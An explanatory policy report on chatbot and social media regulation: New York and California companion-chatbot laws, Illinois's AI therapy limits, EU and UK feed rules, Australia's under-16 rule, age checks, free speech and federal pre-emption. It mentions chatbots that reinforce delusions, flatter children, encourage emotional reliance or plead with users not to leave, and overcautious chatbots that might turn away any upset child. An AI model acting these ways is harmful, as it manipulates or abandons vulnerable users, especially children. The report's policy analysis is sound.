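If ChatGPT raised every user's risk of psychosis by 10%, thousands more people would become ill each year. But each patient would have only a 9% chance of being one of those extra cases, so none could win a lawsuit on the statistics alone. Some might win with a chat log that showed the chatbot reinforcing a delusion. Even where patients couldn't prove their cases, a regulator could require a safer design without identifying which of them the chatbot had harmed.

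## What have lawmakers and regulators done?

Most of the new rules are meant to protect children, and most are too recent for anyone to know whether they work. A dozen American states have passed chatbot safety laws, the European Union and Britain regulate feeds, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. The clearest early results come from Australia, where most under-16s were still using social media three months after the rule took effect.

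### Duties on companion chatbots

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The protocol must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Eichen and Leong say in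 *Adam's Law* (2026) that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

SB 243 relies on crisis referrals and break reminders. Researchers have not shown that referrals from chatbots prevent suicides, and break reminders are largely untested. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they issued. A large number could mean that many users were in danger, or only that the software issued referrals too readily.

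California's second chatbot law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit under-18s to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child
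- flattering the child out of proportion to the context
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or telling a suitable adult about a safety concern

For children, companies must also turn off notifications and memory across conversations, and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so the time limits are stricter than those in TikTok's tool, which barely reduced teenagers' use. But a child could still switch to another company's chatbot.

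Under California's enacted chatbot law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It does not have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. These terms are weaker than those Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm.

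The law's timetable could weaken it in two ways. The law repeals SB 243's special duties to minors on 1 January 2027, six months before the new ones begin, so California will not require break reminders during those months. The first independent audits are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, although they must meet the other requirements.

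New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for under-18s, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several categories were broadly worded or undefined (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Regulators may struggle to enforce the ban on flattery, since trained clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. A company might also make its chatbot cold to comply, which could drive away some of the children the law is meant to protect.

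| Law | In force | Who can sue | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone the violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
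| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | The child or a parent | Actual damages |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |

Twelve US states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* by LaCasse. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and content that encourages self-harm.

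The strictest American duties apply only to minors, so they would not have protected most of the patients in published reports of AI-associated psychosis, who were adults. The attorneys general of 42 American states and territories addressed this gap on 10 December 2025 in a letter to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to independent audits and to notifying users exposed to such outputs. The letter created no new duties, but the attorneys general warned that the companies' chatbots might already violate state law.

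The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders do not accuse a company of breaking the law, but they can produce information that companies would not publish voluntarily and that the FTC can use in later cases.

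The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether ordinary flattery counts as purposeful manipulation. Companion apps that plead with users not to leave seem more likely to count, but a regulator would still have to link the pleading to significant harm.

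### Limits on AI therapy

Illinois went furthest in August 2025, with a law that took effect immediately. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy through AI, and prohibits AI from making treatment decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations. Therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, note-taking. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

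The law applies to services offered as therapy, so it does little about people who choose to use ChatGPT as a therapist. The makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, blocked new users in Illinois and complained that the law had banned apps like theirs but not general-purpose chatbots. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. The best trial results for chatbots come from programs built and supervised for treatment, and some people in Illinois who lose access to one may turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, though nobody has measured how many do.

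The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. As of November 2026, the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care. A company can avoid review by marketing its chatbot for "wellness", even if users treat it as a therapist. In California, Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it.

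### Duties on feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services pose, including risks to mental well-being, and to reduce them. They must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. These duties began to apply in August 2023, and the European Commission can fine a platform that breaches them up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

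The European Commission's quickest success concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days. In August 2024 the company made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. This removed the feature before it had spread widely, but no one has measured whether users slept better or felt happier as a result.

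Changing the main feed takes longer. In February 2026, two years after it began investigating TikTok, the Commission preliminarily found that the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. It said the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. TikTok disputed this. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission has also been investigating Facebook and Instagram over addictive design since May 2024.

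Britain's Online Safety Act focuses on the content children see. Since 25 July 2025, platforms have had to keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Molly Rose Foundation tested TikTok and Instagram before these duties began, so repeating its tests would show whether the feeds had changed, although they would not measure lost sleep among children.

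The Act was written with social media and search engines in mind. In early 2026, Ofcom explained that the Act did not cover some chatbots that only talk to one user at a time and do not search the web, and the government promised to extend the law to them.

American states have regulated how feeds are designed, partly because free-speech law makes it hard to regulate posts. California's 2024 law restricts feeds that select posts using information about a child. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids* (2024). New York passed a similar law in 2024, but it takes effect only after the attorney general completes detailed rules.

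AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, goes further. From January 2027, social media companies must either keep under-16s off their platforms or stop offering them features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. Meta, Google and TikTok sued to block the law in early November 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Meta had agreed to make similar changes in its settlement with the states (KALW, 2026, *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids*). The changes are evidently feasible, then, although a company may agree in a settlement to something that a state has no power to impose.

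No experiment has tested AB 1709's combination of changes on children. In trials with adults, changing the ranking did not detectably improve well-being. The best reason to expect a benefit is that children may sleep more. A study could measure this soon after the law takes effect.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat and X to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The law does not punish children or their parents. Platforms that systematically fail to comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum.

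Platforms deactivated about 4.7 million accounts, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That number overstates how many children left the platforms, because many had several accounts or opened new ones. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, is tracking the results in a two-year study, which surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first figures.

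| Under-16s who | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, but use fell by less than half as much. Some children probably kept watching after losing their accounts. Platforms then have less data about them, which may make recommendations less personal, but the children also lose any protections attached to a teenager's account.

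A smaller study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 from before the rule until three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15–19% of the adolescents used fake accounts and 9–29% used someone else's. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but the most common checks involved stating their age or submitting a photo. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, who were free to hold accounts.

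Neither study shows that the rule can't work. The regulator attributes the results to platforms' weak age checks, and in March it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The government compared the rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Teenagers drink despite that limit, but it may delay or reduce their drinking. Children who have never had an account may also find it easier to go without one than children who had to give theirs up.

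Australia's regulator has so far found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots since the country banned social media for under-16s, according to Holt (2026) in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. Such a change was a feared side effect of the ban.

The main results so far concern accounts and use, not mental health, and any early effect on mental health would be very hard to detect. If giving up social media improves a child's well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults in 2018, a 4.4-percentage-point fall in the share of children who use it would raise average well-being by about 0.004 standard deviations (0.044 × 0.09). Detecting that would take roughly a million children in each group, so if Australian children's average well-being doesn't change in the first year, this will be very weak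 evidence that social media is harmless. Too few children have left to test Haidt's theory that a whole peer group would benefit from leaving together.

Indonesia, France, Denmark, Spain, Germany, Greece and Malaysia have introduced or are considering similar age limits, mostly at 15 or 16, without waiting for the results. Britain, Norway and Türkiye have also moved towards such limits.

### Age checks and privacy

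A rule that protects only children requires checking adults' ages too, which can expose people to new risks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Some of those users had submitted their IDs to prove their age.

Lawmakers have tried several ways to reduce this risk. In California, a phone's operating system will collect the user's age during set-up and share only which of four age brackets they are in with apps. This reveals little, but a child who sets up a phone alone can enter a false age. For chatbots on websites, California's proposed rules would allow face scans, ID checks or cryptographic methods, in which a trusted organisation confirms that someone is an adult without revealing who they are. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not need a government ID and to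 delete the age data afterwards.

Adam's Law also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the protections for children. This protects privacy, but adults would face a two-hour daily limit until the company knew they were adults, so most companies will probably prefer to check ages. Requiring safer designs for everyone, as the Digital Services Act partly does, protects privacy most but restricts adults who want other designs.

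### Free speech

Meta argues that AB 1709 would make California "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". The digital rights group EFF considers the law effectively a ban on social media for under-16s, and a threat to everyone's privacy and free speech. EPIC, a privacy group, opposes outright bans but supports AB 1709 because it restricts manipulative features instead of children's access to platforms. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether platforms will redesign their apps for under-16s or exclude them, which depends largely on how much it costs a company to run a second version.

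In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, but did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. Lower courts have since tended to favour the states. In 2025 one federal appeals court let most of California's 2024 feed law stand, and another allowed Florida to enforce a law on addictive features while a challenge continued. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the addictive design of feeds was not protected speech, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. EPIC had filed a brief supporting that position.

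A state needs more evidence to defend a law that restricts speech because of its content than a law that restricts a product's design. For a content restriction, the state usually has to show that the law is necessary to prevent a real harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only correlations with aggression. Most research on feeds and teenagers also shows only correlations, so a ban on endless scrolling is more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on posts about dieting.

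Rules on what a chatbot can tell a child will face similar challenges. New York's ban on flattery restricts the content of replies more directly than a limit on notifications does, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech.

### Young people who have nobody else

Restrictions may hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. A gay teenager in a hostile family may have found their only friends online, and some young people confide only in a chatbot. EFF argues that AB 1709 would cut young people off from essential information and experiences. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards to age checks and bans. Ambrose was writing for a think tank that receives money from technology companies.

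Parental controls depend on parents who are willing and able to help. They may do little for a neglected child, and an alert could endanger a child whose parents are violent. Adam's Law partly addresses this by limiting alerts and allowing chatbots to give children information about abuse. But a company worried about lawsuits might interpret the ban on encouraging emotional reliance so broadly that its chatbot turns away any child who is upset. Regulators could test how often chatbots refuse to talk to distressed children, as well as how often they write something harmful.

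### State laws and Congress

Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that companies could face a patchwork of conflicting rules. A single federal law would be simpler, and it could protect children in states that have done nothing. But if it was weak and overrode state laws, many children would lose protection.

The House passed a package of child safety bills in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee advanced four proposals in all, some of them on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Other bills would set federal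 rules for companion chatbots, including one that would ban them from romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). In late October, states were still legislating without federal rules.

The dispute over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, extends well beyond mental health. In June the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A House draft that month would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe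 models*, 2026). Congress could resolve much of the conflict by setting a federal minimum and letting states add to it, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

Supporters of early action argue that good evidence could take a decade, by which time today's children would be adults, and that waiting for proof rewards companies for not looking for it. Opponents reply that adults have panicked about many new technologies, that governments seldom repeal useless rules, and that people who lose help because of a rule are harder to notice than people harmed by a product.

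An example with invented numbers shows what a state's decision to restrict chatbots depends on. If chatbots make mental illness worse, the restriction would prevent 500 serious crises a year. Whether or not they do, the restriction would cause 100 a year by cutting people off from help.

| Chance that chatbots make illness worse | Expected crises prevented | Crises caused | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
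| 10% | 50 | 100 | 50 more crises |
| 20% | 100 | 100 | No change |
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 100 fewer crises |

The state can therefore be justified in acting even if it thinks chatbots probably aren't harmful. It can do better by making the rule temporary. Suppose there is a 40% chance that chatbots are harmful, and a study will settle the question in two years. If they are harmful, the state keeps the rule and prevents a net 400 crises a year. If not, it repeals the rule. The expected benefit after the study is 40% of 400, or 160 fewer crises a year, compared with 100 fewer if the state keeps the rule regardless of the result.

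This works only if the state would actually repeal the rule and researchers still have unrestricted users to study. Introducing a rule at different times in different places would preserve a comparison group. American states are doing this unintentionally, but which states adopt a rule, and when, is not random.

How much evidence a rule needs also depends on how much harm the rule could do. Incident reporting and safety audits take nothing away from users, so a small chance of serious harm from a product is enough to justify them. Turning off notifications for children takes little away from them and is easy to reverse. Banning all under-16s from social media, or all unlicensed chatbots from providing therapy, could deprive some people of help they can't get elsewhere, so those rules need stronger evidence and an early check on who has lost help.
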